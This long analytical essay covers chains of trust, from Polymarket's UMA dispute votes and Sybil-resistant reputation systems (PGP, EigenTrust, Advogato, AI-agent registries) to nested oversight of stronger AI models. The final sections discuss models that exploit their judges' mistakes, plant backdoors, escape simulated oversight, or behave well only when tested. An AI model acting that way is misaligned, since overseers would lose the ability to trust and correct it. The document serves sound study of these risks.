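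The June 2026 dispute over the company Strategy is an even purer case. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Traders had bet on whether it would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that proposers twice answered "no" and challengers disputed it both times, which sent the question to a vote. Markets with later deadlines had already paid out on "yes" without dispute, so the only open question was whether a May sale counted if nobody could confirm it until June. Polymarket told voters in a notice that later confirmation didn't qualify, and while the vote was pending, "no" tickets traded at 89 cents.

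Polymarket writes the rules for its markets, and its notices may clarify those rules but not change their basic intent. In a dispute like this one, a notice from Polymarket gives voters an obvious answer to coordinate on, however they read the wording themselves. Polymarket can therefore strongly influence the outcome, even though the token holders formally decide it.

#### The Iran peace deal

The largest dispute of 2026 was about both what had happened and what the contract's wording meant. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that by mid-June traders had exchanged more than $345 million over whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal. One contract required a "permanent" deal by 15 June. Its rules, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, allowed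 an agreement to qualify by signalling a "lasting end to hostilities".

The two countries announced an agreement the weekend before the deadline. Its text declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but also committed them to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. Whether that counts as permanent depends on how one reads the rules. The formal signing took place on 17 June, two days late, so a "yes" needed clear public confirmation from both governments before the deadline. Losing bettors told Ynetnews that the United States had never given that confirmation and that Iran had backed away from its own first statement.

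UMA's voters settled the contract as "yes". Omer Aganihu, one of the losing bettors, analysed the vote and found that seven wallets, out of 565 participants, cast 50.3% of the votes, all for "yes". While voting was still under way, The Block found more than 99% of the voting power behind "yes". If the final split was similar, "yes" would have won without those seven wallets. The near-unanimity doesn't show that the ruling was right, though, because voters who expected the large holders to vote "yes" had good reason to join them.

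### Who the voters are

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of UMA's voting records. Chepkova (2026) discusses it in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, and The Defiant gives the main results:

- In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.
- At least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts.
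- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the answer.

Bloomberg also found that voting power was concentrated. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine wallets controlled over half of the tokens used in dispute votes.

Splitting tokens among many wallets brings no extra votes, so false identities are less of a threat here than in a vote by headcount. But they make the voters harder to study. One person may own several of the ten largest wallets, or bet from an account that nobody can link to their votes, so concentration and conflicts of interest could be worse than these figures indicate.

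UMA has no way to stop people from voting on their own bets. For a voter with $100,000 riding on "yes", losing a few tokens is a minor expense. Aganihu found links between at least three wallets that bet on "yes" in the Iran market and also voted for it. Letting voters judge their own bets is a serious weakness, though none of these figures shows how many rulings would have changed without the conflicted votes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling markets is open to manipulation.

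Hart Lambur, one of UMA's founders, rejected claims of manipulation after the dispute over Zelensky's suit. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority across a transparent framework. In March 2026, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and promised fixes.

The 0.2% figure is plausible, but it counts a contract with a few hundred dollars in it the same as the Iran deal contract. In data from October 2025, Wen, Zhou and Huang found disputes in 558 of 140,582 events, or about 0.4%, and those events accounted for $972 million in trading. Disputes have also become more common. Polymarket recorded more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025.

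A low rate of votes is reassuring only if the unchallenged answers are right. In large markets they probably are, since the losing traders have a strong reason to object. Small markets have fewer people watching. Polymarket could estimate how often unchallenged answers are wrong by auditing a random sample of them. Most, such as sports results, would be easy to check.

### Language models as voters

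Wen, Zhou and Huang tested whether language models could replace the voters. They gave five models with web access the rules of 259 markets that traders had disputed and UMA had settled, and told them to use only information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with the final result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
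| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% |

The models were also consistent, with Qwen Max giving the same answer all three times in 96% of markets. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably match the results more closely.

The study treats UMA's result as ground truth, even though that result is what losing traders dispute. In the Ukraine market, a model would have scored a point for saying that the countries had a deal. Models that agree with UMA equally often can also differ in accuracy. Suppose UMA is right in 90% of yes-or-no disputes and a model agrees with it 90% of the time. If the model disagrees only where UMA is wrong, it is always right. If it disagrees only where UMA is right, it shares all of UMA's mistakes, adds as many of its own, and is right 80% of the time.

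A model can also match the voters by using the same cues. Before the vote on Strategy, for instance, it could have read Polymarket's notice and the market price. Not every result in the sample came from voters. The researchers included any settled market with at least one dispute, but under Polymarket's procedure a single dispute leads only to a new proposal, which becomes final if nobody challenges it. The researchers also don't say how well a simple rule, such as always choosing the more common answer, would have done.

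A fairer test would use disputes about facts that later became clear, such as whether a deal existed on a given date, and would compare both the models' and the voters' answers with those facts. Disputes about wording can't be checked this way, so the nearest thing to ground truth would be how ordinary readers understood the rules before they knew which reading would pay them.

In a second experiment, the models predicted from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. Half of the test markets had been disputed, so guessing would score 50%. The best model reached 57% and the worst 40%. Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that disputes come mainly from events, not from obviously unclear rules. The Strategy market fits this, since few people reading a question about selling bitcoin by 31 May would have thought to ask about a sale that became public on 1 June. More careful drafting would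 help with ambiguities that someone can foresee, but may not do much about the others.

### What had changed by December 2026

In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved parties to propose answers for Polymarket, although anyone can still challenge a proposal, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. This should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it does not change the vote.

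Polymarket also no longer uses votes to settle contracts on whether an asset's price will go up or down. These now settle on average prices from Chainlink, a data service, and the same prices always give the same result. Hyperliquid, a competitor, applies this idea more widely. It settles its markets from data sources named in advance, using automated software run by the operators of its blockchain. At Kalshi, a regulated exchange, the company itself handles disputes. Traders then have to trust the source, the operators or the exchange. A named source is a better way to end the chain of checks where a reliable measurement exists, as it does for prices, but no data feed could have settled the question of whether Zelensky wore a suit.

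The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure* reported that some observers expected Polymarket to issue its own token, which might replace UMA's in disputes. In December 2026, Polymarket's documentation still described the UMA vote. That month, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported a new dispute over wallets thought to belong to bitcoin's inventor, after challengers objected to two "yes" answers.

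The second version of Polymarket's software gives named operators a larger role. In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin examined the new link between Polymarket and UMA. Its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) says that UMA's staff open each question and that a result becomes final only when an approved "resolver" enters it. If the process gets stuck, a market can stay unsettled indefinitely unless the operators step in, and in some cases a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator has to supply the answer.

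The auditors found no critical or high-severity flaws. But they assumed that everyone with special permissions is honest and competent, and they treated UMA's voting system as trusted and out of scope. Their report is evidence that the software will pass on the voters' answer correctly, whatever that answer is.

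## Webs of trust and reputation scores

UMA guards against false identities by counting tokens instead of people, while webs of trust and reputation systems weight people by who vouches for them. To find out whether a stranger is honest, a user asks people they already trust, or people those people trust. Any of them may be careless or dishonest, so the user needs a reason to rely on them too.

### Signing keys in PGP

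The best-known web of trust belongs to PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Every user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user. Anyone can create a key and label it "Alice", so a sender needs evidence that the key is Alice's. If Bob has met Alice and checked her passport, he can sign her key with his own. Carol, who has never met Alice, can then accept the key if she relies on Bob's check.

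Carol decides whose signatures count. In GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, she marks how far she trusts each acquaintance to check keys. By default, the software accepts a key once one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. If it accepts a forged key, signatures made with that key don't count toward accepting other keys unless Carol also marks the key's supposed owner as trusted.

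When Bob signs Alice's key, he vouches for her identity, not her honesty. A swindler with a valid passport can collect as many signatures as anyone else. Bob can confirm Alice's identity in a few minutes by checking her key against her passport, but he has no similar test for honesty.

Carol may know from long experience that Bob says only what he believes, but if he tells her that Alice is honest, he could still be wrong because he is a poor judge of character. Some of the systems that Levien (2002) reviews in *Attack resistant trust metrics* therefore record trust in a person's conduct separately from trust in their recommendations. This distinction doesn't guarantee security, since other researchers found that one of these systems was no harder to attack than a rule that accepts anyone at the end of any chain of endorsements.

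PGP's web of trust never spread far beyond technical users. People had to meet to compare keys, then judge how careful each acquaintance was. Messaging apps such as Signal now fetch keys automatically and leave any further checking to the user.

In June 2019, attackers added tens of thousands of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers. The public key servers accepted signatures from anybody and, by design, never deleted them. Importing one of these keys could make GnuPG unusable. GnuPG soon began ignoring, by default, any signatures on key server downloads that weren't made by the key's owner, and a new server opened that month didn't distribute such signatures at all. The junk signatures hadn't made anyone trust a false key, but they took away the main way for strangers to find each other's endorsements. Some close-knit groups, such as the developers of the Debian operating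 system, still sign one another's keys.

### EigenTrust and the ring

Carol had to judge every introducer herself. EigenTrust, a 2003 design for file-sharing networks, calculates one public score for everybody. It comes from Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each party counts its good downloads from every other party, subtracts the bad ones, and treats negative results as zero. It then divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to these totals. The score of party *i* is

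*tᵢ* = (1 − *r*) Σⱼ *cⱼᵢtⱼ* + *rpᵢ*,

where *cⱼᵢ* is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *i*. The sum adds up the ratings that *i* receives, weighted by the scores of the parties who gave them. The remaining share, *r*, always returns to a list of pre-trusted parties, and *pᵢ* is *i*'s portion of it, which is zero for anyone not on the list. Since every score depends on other scores, the network starts from the pre-trusted list and recalculates until the numbers settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 parties, this took fewer than ten rounds.

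Now suppose an honest group gives 5% of its trust to a ring whose members rate only one another, and that everyone on the pre-trusted list is honest. The ring's total score *R* must satisfy

*R* = (1 − *r*)[*R* + 0.05(1 − *R*)],

which gives

*R* = 0.05(1 − *r*) / [1 − 0.95(1 − *r*)].

With *r* = 0, the ring ends up with all the trust, because ratings lead into it but not back out. Someone who follows ratings at random has a 5% chance of entering the ring at each step in the honest group, and a 92% chance of being in it after 50 steps. A positive *r* adds a chance at every step of jumping back to a pre-trusted party. This happens about every seven steps with *r* = 0.15, and every two with *r* = 0.5.

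The result depends heavily on who is on the list:

| *r* | Ring's share if the whole list is honest | If one of three on the list belongs to the ring | If all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 22% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 37% | 100% |

The recursion itself treats the honest group and the ring alike. Honest users have some ground truth, because they can open a file and see whether it is genuine, but the formula handles their ratings the same way as invented ones. The pre-trusted list determines which ratings carry weight. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few parties, such as the network's designers, and leave open how best to choose them. A short list is easier to vet, but each mistake on it does more damage.

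Raising *r* doesn't correct a bad list. As *r* approaches one, the scores reproduce the list, so the ring's share in the middle column approaches one-third. A high *r* also makes little use of what everyone else knows, because the weight of ratings *n* steps from the list shrinks as (1 − *r*)ⁿ, much as influence fades along a chain of checkers.

The ring's total is 22% however many identities it has, so members of a smaller ring score higher on average. With 100 honest parties and ten ring members, ring members average 2.2% and honest parties 0.78%. Anyone who picked the parties with the highest scores would do worse than by picking at random.

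#### Honest conduct, dishonest recommendations

EigenTrust assumes that parties who share genuine files will usually rate others honestly. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, its scores worked against simple attacks. When 40% of the network colluded and shared only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fakes without the scores and about 10% with them. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%.

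The researchers then split the attackers into two groups. "Spies" shared only genuine files and gave all their trust to accomplices, who shared only fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got other users to download roughly 5,000 fake files, twice as many as when each attacker shared both kinds. Checking the spies' files would never expose them. A network could catch them by separately scoring their recommendations, based on whether people who followed those recommendations got genuine files.

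Reputation scores can also miss rare but serious betrayals. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust doesn't address a party that sends one virus in every hundred files. Similarly, a coding model could earn an excellent score on 99 programs and then put a back door in the next.

### How many people is a stranger?

EigenTrust's simulated users made 10% of their downloads from parties with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a reputation. In a Sybil attack, one party could fill this group with false identities, using each to send one fake file before abandoning it. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making new identities harder to obtain, for instance by requiring each newcomer to solve a puzzle that computers couldn't. This is a weak barrier now that AI models can solve many such puzzles.

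*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that requiring each identity to solve a computational puzzle does not fully prevent fake identities. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as ten people, because the attacker can solve ten copies of any puzzle that user can solve in the time allowed. If the puzzles are given at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many identities as it likes.

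Vouching makes it easier for an attacker to add fake identities to a network. If the network accepts anyone with five endorsements from existing members, an attacker who already controls ten members can endorse an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with no more power than the weakest user can add many identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of five and collect enough endorsements for 200 identities.

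Douceur concluded that without a central authority to confirm identities, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Everyone would need nearly equal resources, all tests would have to happen at once, and the number of endorsements required would have to exceed the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. He noted that this undermines systems like PGP's, in which people vouch for one another in chains. PGP users avoid part of the problem by meeting in person to check each other's passports, but they then rely on the passport office as the authority.

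#### Copying the whole network

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a related result about reputation functions, which calculate scores from ratings. As Traupman explains, a reputation function is symmetric if relabelling the parties doesn't change their scores, so that only the pattern of ratings matters. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric function resists false identities unless it gives everyone the same score.

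Tang (2008) sketches the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. An attacker creates a fake copy of every other party and reproduces all the ratings among them, including those to and from the attacker. The network now consists of two identical halves that meet at the attacker. Every honest party has exactly the same score as its copy, because the pattern of ratings doesn't distinguish them. The top scorer is therefore either the attacker or someone tied with a copy the attacker controls.

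A chosen starting point breaks the symmetry. The attacker can copy a pre-trusted party's ratings but can't put the copy on EigenTrust's list. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric functions resist false identities. For example, Carol could rank strangers by the shortest chain of ratings connecting them to her. If only the attacker rates the false identities, every chain from Carol to them passes through the attacker, so they can't bring the attacker closer to her.

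A system that resists false identities can still be manipulated. Tang points out that it may stop attackers from raising their own scores but still let them overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. The shortest chain may also lead to the ring if Carol trusts the wrong person at the start.

### Letting in a limited number

A system may not need to keep out every false identity if it can limit how many get in. Levien first shows why this is hard if the system judges candidates one by one. Suppose a member got in with only three endorsements. An attacker who takes over those three endorsers' accounts can make them endorse a false identity instead. Apart from the name, the network looks the same as before, so any method that accepted the member must also accept the false identity. The attacker can repeat this for as many identities as it likes.

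Advogato, Levien's website for free-software developers, judged all its members together. Its method treats trust as a fluid that flows along endorsements from a few chosen members, called the seed. Each member can take in only a limited amount, and this capacity shrinks with distance from the seed. A member with a capacity of 9, for example, uses one unit for their own admission and can pass on the other eight.

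If three honest members, each with a capacity of 3, endorse a ring by mistake, at most six units can flow into it, so at most six of its identities can be accepted, whether it has ten or 10,000. A mistake nearer the seed does more damage, since a single member with a capacity of 9 could let in eight.

The ring can also crowd out honest newcomers, because both compete for the same flow. A new endorsement can even remove someone else who had been accepted. Levien shows that this is unavoidable, because a method in which new endorsements never removed anyone would be open to the earlier attack.

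After about 18 months, Advogato had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam, which Levien called strong anecdotal evidence. This result is encouraging, but acceptance only let members post and edit project pages, so a serious attacker had little to gain.

Levien rejected the argument that attacks on weaker methods prove the need for a central identity service. His disagreement with Douceur is partly a difference in aims, because Douceur asked how to exclude false identities and Levien asked how to limit the number accepted. Whoever chooses Advogato's seed also acts as a small central authority. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) similarly try to limit what an attacker gains from false identities instead of preventing them.

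### Reputation registries for AI agents

AI agents have begun to hire and pay one another, often without a person reviewing the seller. The ERC-8004 standard, live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, gives agents public identities and lets their clients leave ratings. It also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026 and found no working version of the registry for independent checks.

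They flagged reviewers as probable Sybils if the first funds in their accounts came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings | Median cost of pushing a score past 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
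| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

Attacks are easy because the registry bars only an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and they can get around this by opening a new account. The standard score is a plain average, and a single rating can be almost any number. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

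Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, since a company might fund new accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

Their purpose is less clear. For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base, so some of these groups may not be rings promoting their own members. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money as a result.

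The ratings also have little connection to ground truth. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came without evidence of a payment or a task. Under ERC-8004, users decide which reviewers count, and others are expected to build reputation systems for reviewers. Those systems would face the same problem with their own ratings of reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, limiting the combined influence of accounts with the same funder, and making influence more expensive when more money depends on the score. Requiring a transaction would do little by itself, because colluding accounts could pay one another and keep the money within the group.

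#### Limiting what a ring can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) applies the idea of limited flow to payments. It builds on *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove), an earlier system that calculated reputations for online marketplaces from networks of successful past sales. In AgentValve, an agent can pay a seller only if enough unused trust connects them. Each payment ties up trust along its route. A good or neutral review frees that trust for later payments, and a bad review destroys it.

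Suppose only two links, each with a capacity of $10, lead from honest agents to a ring. Honest buyers can then have at most $20 at risk in the ring at any time. Its members can create more identities or extend $1,000 of trust to each other, but every payment from outside still has to cross one of those two links.

A ring could also attack as a buyer, leaving false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by making the ring buy from honest sellers first and by capping the length of each route. If routes can have at most four links, every dollar the ring pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust among honest agents.

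Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, and losses stayed within the calculated limit. The test confirms that the software enforces the limit, but the size of the limit depends on how much trust honest agents extend to the ring. Sellers could earn that trust through months of good work and then start to cheat. The network also has to begin with agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and the design includes no method for finding them.

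## AI systems that oversee stronger AI systems

Some AI researchers hope to begin with a model weak enough for people to check directly, instead of assuming that the first agents in a chain are honest. That model would help people check a slightly stronger one, which would help them check the next, and so on, in a process researchers call nested oversight. If every step preserved honesty, people could rely on the reports of a system whose work they could never check alone.

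### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself, and copies of the improved model assist the person in the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person answering with the help of model *M*, so each round trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

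The model starts by answering at random, so at first it can learn only from questions the person can answer unaided. Each round slightly widens the range of questions it can answer. If all goes well, its answers eventually approximate those of an enormous team of copies of the person, though it may arrive at them differently.

Each round passes on a set of questions and answers that convey the person's standards as well as facts, because nobody gives the model a separate definition of a good answer. If the question is which of two transit plans is better, the person decides how much cost and reliability matter, and the model must learn this from the combined answers. The copies must therefore answer subquestions as honestly as the person would. The team must also do at least slightly better than a single copy, or the model has nothing new to learn.

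Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, with a simple program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a table maps each of 64 items to another, and the question is where an item ends up after some number of moves, such as 40. The program splits this into two questions, first where the item is after 20 moves and then where 20 more moves take it from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

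This chain was grounded, because the program always received the true answer to any question that needed only one look at the table. Accuracy still fell slightly with each extra level, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. If every answer needs two correct ones from the level below and also has a 0.1% chance of a new mistake, the chance of a correct answer after *d* levels is 0.999 raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1. That is 97% for five levels and 36% for ten.

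### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using weaker models to help the user judge stronger ones, whereas in iterated amplification the model learns to copy a team. The user rates a first agent's work, and a reward model learns from the ratings what to reward. Once trained, the first agent helps the user rate a second, more capable agent, which later helps with a third. For example, a user who wants to train an agent to write research papers could first train one to review them.

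In this scheme, AI assistants help a user evaluate a stronger agent, and their help has to be complete as well as honest. If a user who can't read code has one assistant to run tests and another to look for unexplained network connections, but none to check what the program deletes, the stronger agent could delete the user's files unnoticed. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what needs checking and another look for omissions, but the second agent could miss some too.

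The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for a yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to judge as to give, but they expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. They compare the argument to mathematical induction, since all the agents are trustworthy if the first one is and each trustworthy agent leads to another. Induction requires every step to hold, but they leave open whether small mistakes would grow or shrink along the chain. The user also contributes a smaller share of the evaluation at each step.

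### How the odds multiply

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often nested oversight would succeed. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. From the results, they gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

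1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then measured how skill in each game rose with general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They could use these trends to calculate the odds of success for a chain of any length. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for its steps. The table gives their estimates for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

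| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The two lowest figures are close to the 9% score that a chess player can expect against someone rated 400 points higher.

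In Backdoor Code, attackers improved quickly as models' general ability increased, while overseers hardly improved. More capable attackers were mainly better at writing back doors that worked, and their working back doors were no harder to detect, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

Dividing a large gap into small ones helps only up to a limit. In one example game, skill rises one point for each point of general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer. For *n* equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives the following results.

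| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 8% |

An overseer equal in ability to the system it oversees would still win only 91% of the time, so after five steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps in ability. Engels and colleagues find that a single step works best when the attacker is more likely to win at equal ability.

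The experiments tested only single steps, using models that were told to deceive rather than trained to. Real steps may depend on one another, since a later overseer could catch an earlier mistake or make it worse. The percentages are therefore rough, but in any chain where one failure is final, the chance of overall success still falls as steps are added.

### Judging a critique of a critique

If judging gets easier at each level of a chain of oversight, people might keep control of the chain by judging only the top level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions in five subjects. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique and chose their own answer. Still others read two critiques and did the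 same.

Accuracy in mathematics was 66% for first answers, 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% one level further. The pattern was similar in the other subjects, and people generally became more confident without taking longer.

However, a person who judges two critiques can draw on four other people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each critique of critiques with a majority vote among simpler critiques that took about the same total effort. The advantage shrank to four percentage points in mathematics and disappeared in Chinese reading comprehension. Most of these differences are small, since each subject had 64 questions and one question accounts for 1.6 points.

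The same people then judged the work of two language models on harder questions, where the models beat them. The models wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique.

| Test and model | Person alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Judging two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
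| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did far better when they could see the models' work than when they worked alone, and they usually did better than the models had at the level below. But the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, so the results give little evidence that critiques keep getting easier to judge as the chain gets longer. The results also come from models that weren't trying to mislead anyone.

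Models gained little from critiquing their own answers and then their own critiques. On questions it often got wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right answer about 98% of the time after reading two correct answers and 1% of the time after reading two wrong ones. The figures were almost the same when it judged critiques. The model mostly accepted whatever the two answers or critiques agreed on, much as a judge in the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues came to rely on its critic.

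### Whether a chain inherits its first error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objects that no chain of this kind can correct a flawed first judge. A model trained to win a judge's approval learns whatever the judge approves of, and a capable model will find and exploit the judge's mistakes. In his example, a funder wants an AI to tell it honestly if its forecasts are groundless, but whenever it holds a contest for such criticism, its judges give the prize to an essay that reassures them. A model trained on their verdicts would also learn to reassure them, and would then help to judge its successor by the same standard.

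The solver that learned to impersonate its judge, in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, is evidence for the first part of this.

One reply is that no overseer in the chain faces a much stronger model. Suppose developers have a model that can faithfully do three months of an expert's work. Copies of it could together build and check a model that does six months' work, and twelve such doublings would lead to about a thousand years' worth. If each doubling has a 99% chance of preserving honesty, the whole chain has an 89% chance, but at 95% per doubling the chance falls to 54%. Critics doubt that copies could build and check the stronger model in general, because some work has to happen in sequence and can't be split into shorter pieces.

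Another reply is that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers can avoid repeating its mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on the answers of smaller models that were already more accurate on the task. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. On questions where the smaller model was wrong but the larger model was capable of answering correctly, the larger model was right 72% of the time.

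So a chain of overseers doesn't have to inherit every error. But the errors here were ordinary mistakes on standard tests, and the larger models weren't rewarded for exploiting them. Yudkowsky's objection is about training that does reward a model for finding its supervisor's mistakes, and average accuracy is weak evidence about that case.

The researcher who proposed the doublings accepts that everything depends on whether the first model is honest or merely behaves well when people test it, and Yudkowsky expects the plan to fail at that point. They disagree about whether experiments can settle this. If developers train a model until a test no longer finds dishonesty, they may have removed the dishonesty or only the signs that the test detects. Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only to accept or reject finished models. This weakens the selection for models that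 pass because of flaws in the tests, but enough rejections would still select for such models.

Developers are already handing some of this work to models. Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic has built agents that audit new models, though the agents have many limitations. The researchers interviewed for the article knew of no public test of whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research unsupervised. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is optimistic about building such a model, but said in January that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

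### Letting every level be corrected

Abram Demski's proposal does not require an infallible first judge. In *Learning Normativity*, he points out that children learn correct language from parents who make mistakes, rules with exceptions and dictionaries with misprints. None of these is the final authority, yet children learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, and some eventually write better than their teachers.

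An AI system could likewise treat each piece of human feedback as evidence, which other evidence may outweigh. It might learn, for example, that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch. The rules for interpreting feedback would also be open to correction, as would the rules for learning those rules, and so on at every level, with no part of the system exempt. People can comment on only so many levels, as *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* notes, so the system would have to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

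This removes the need for certainty at any level, but it still requires a source of corrections. Let *a* be the chance that an honest overseer produces an honest successor, and *b* the chance that a dishonest overseer's successor is honest because something corrects the error. The chance that a successor is honest is then *a* times the chance that its overseer is honest, plus *b* times the chance that its overseer is dishonest. Atkinson and Peijnenburg used this equation for chains of fallible support. The product that Engels and colleagues calculate is the case where *b* is zero.

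With *a* = 0.999 and *b* = 0, the chance that the thousandth model is honest is about 37%, and it keeps falling after that. With *b* = 0.1, the chance settles at about 99%. Demski's approach is therefore very valuable if overseers correct errors even one time in ten. But an overseer that shares the error, or has learned to defend it, can't correct it.

Demski found a version of this problem when he tried to make the idea precise. *Recursive Quantilizers II* uses quantilization, a cautious method of choosing in which the system picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a set of options that people consider fairly safe. If a fraction *c* of the whole set would be catastrophic, the risk of picking a catastrophic option is at most *c*/*q*. If *c* is one in 100,000 and *q* is 1%, the risk is at most one in 1,000.

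In the recursive version, each round's choice helps to define what counts as good and safe in the next. The risks add up, so if each round carries a risk of up to one in 1,000, the guarantee no longer limits the total risk after 1,000 rounds. If the system improved enough at recognising catastrophes to halve the risk each round, the total would never exceed one in 500. Demski hoped for an argument of this kind but couldn't show that the improvement would be fast enough.

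Demski also concluded that the system has to start within a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which further corrections lead towards good values. Other, equally consistent sets of values have their own basins, and a system that started in one of those could keep correcting itself towards the wrong values and might stop responding to people who pointed this out. His approach therefore needs a good enough foundation, though not an infallible one. In his design, that foundation is the feedback that people give at the beginning.

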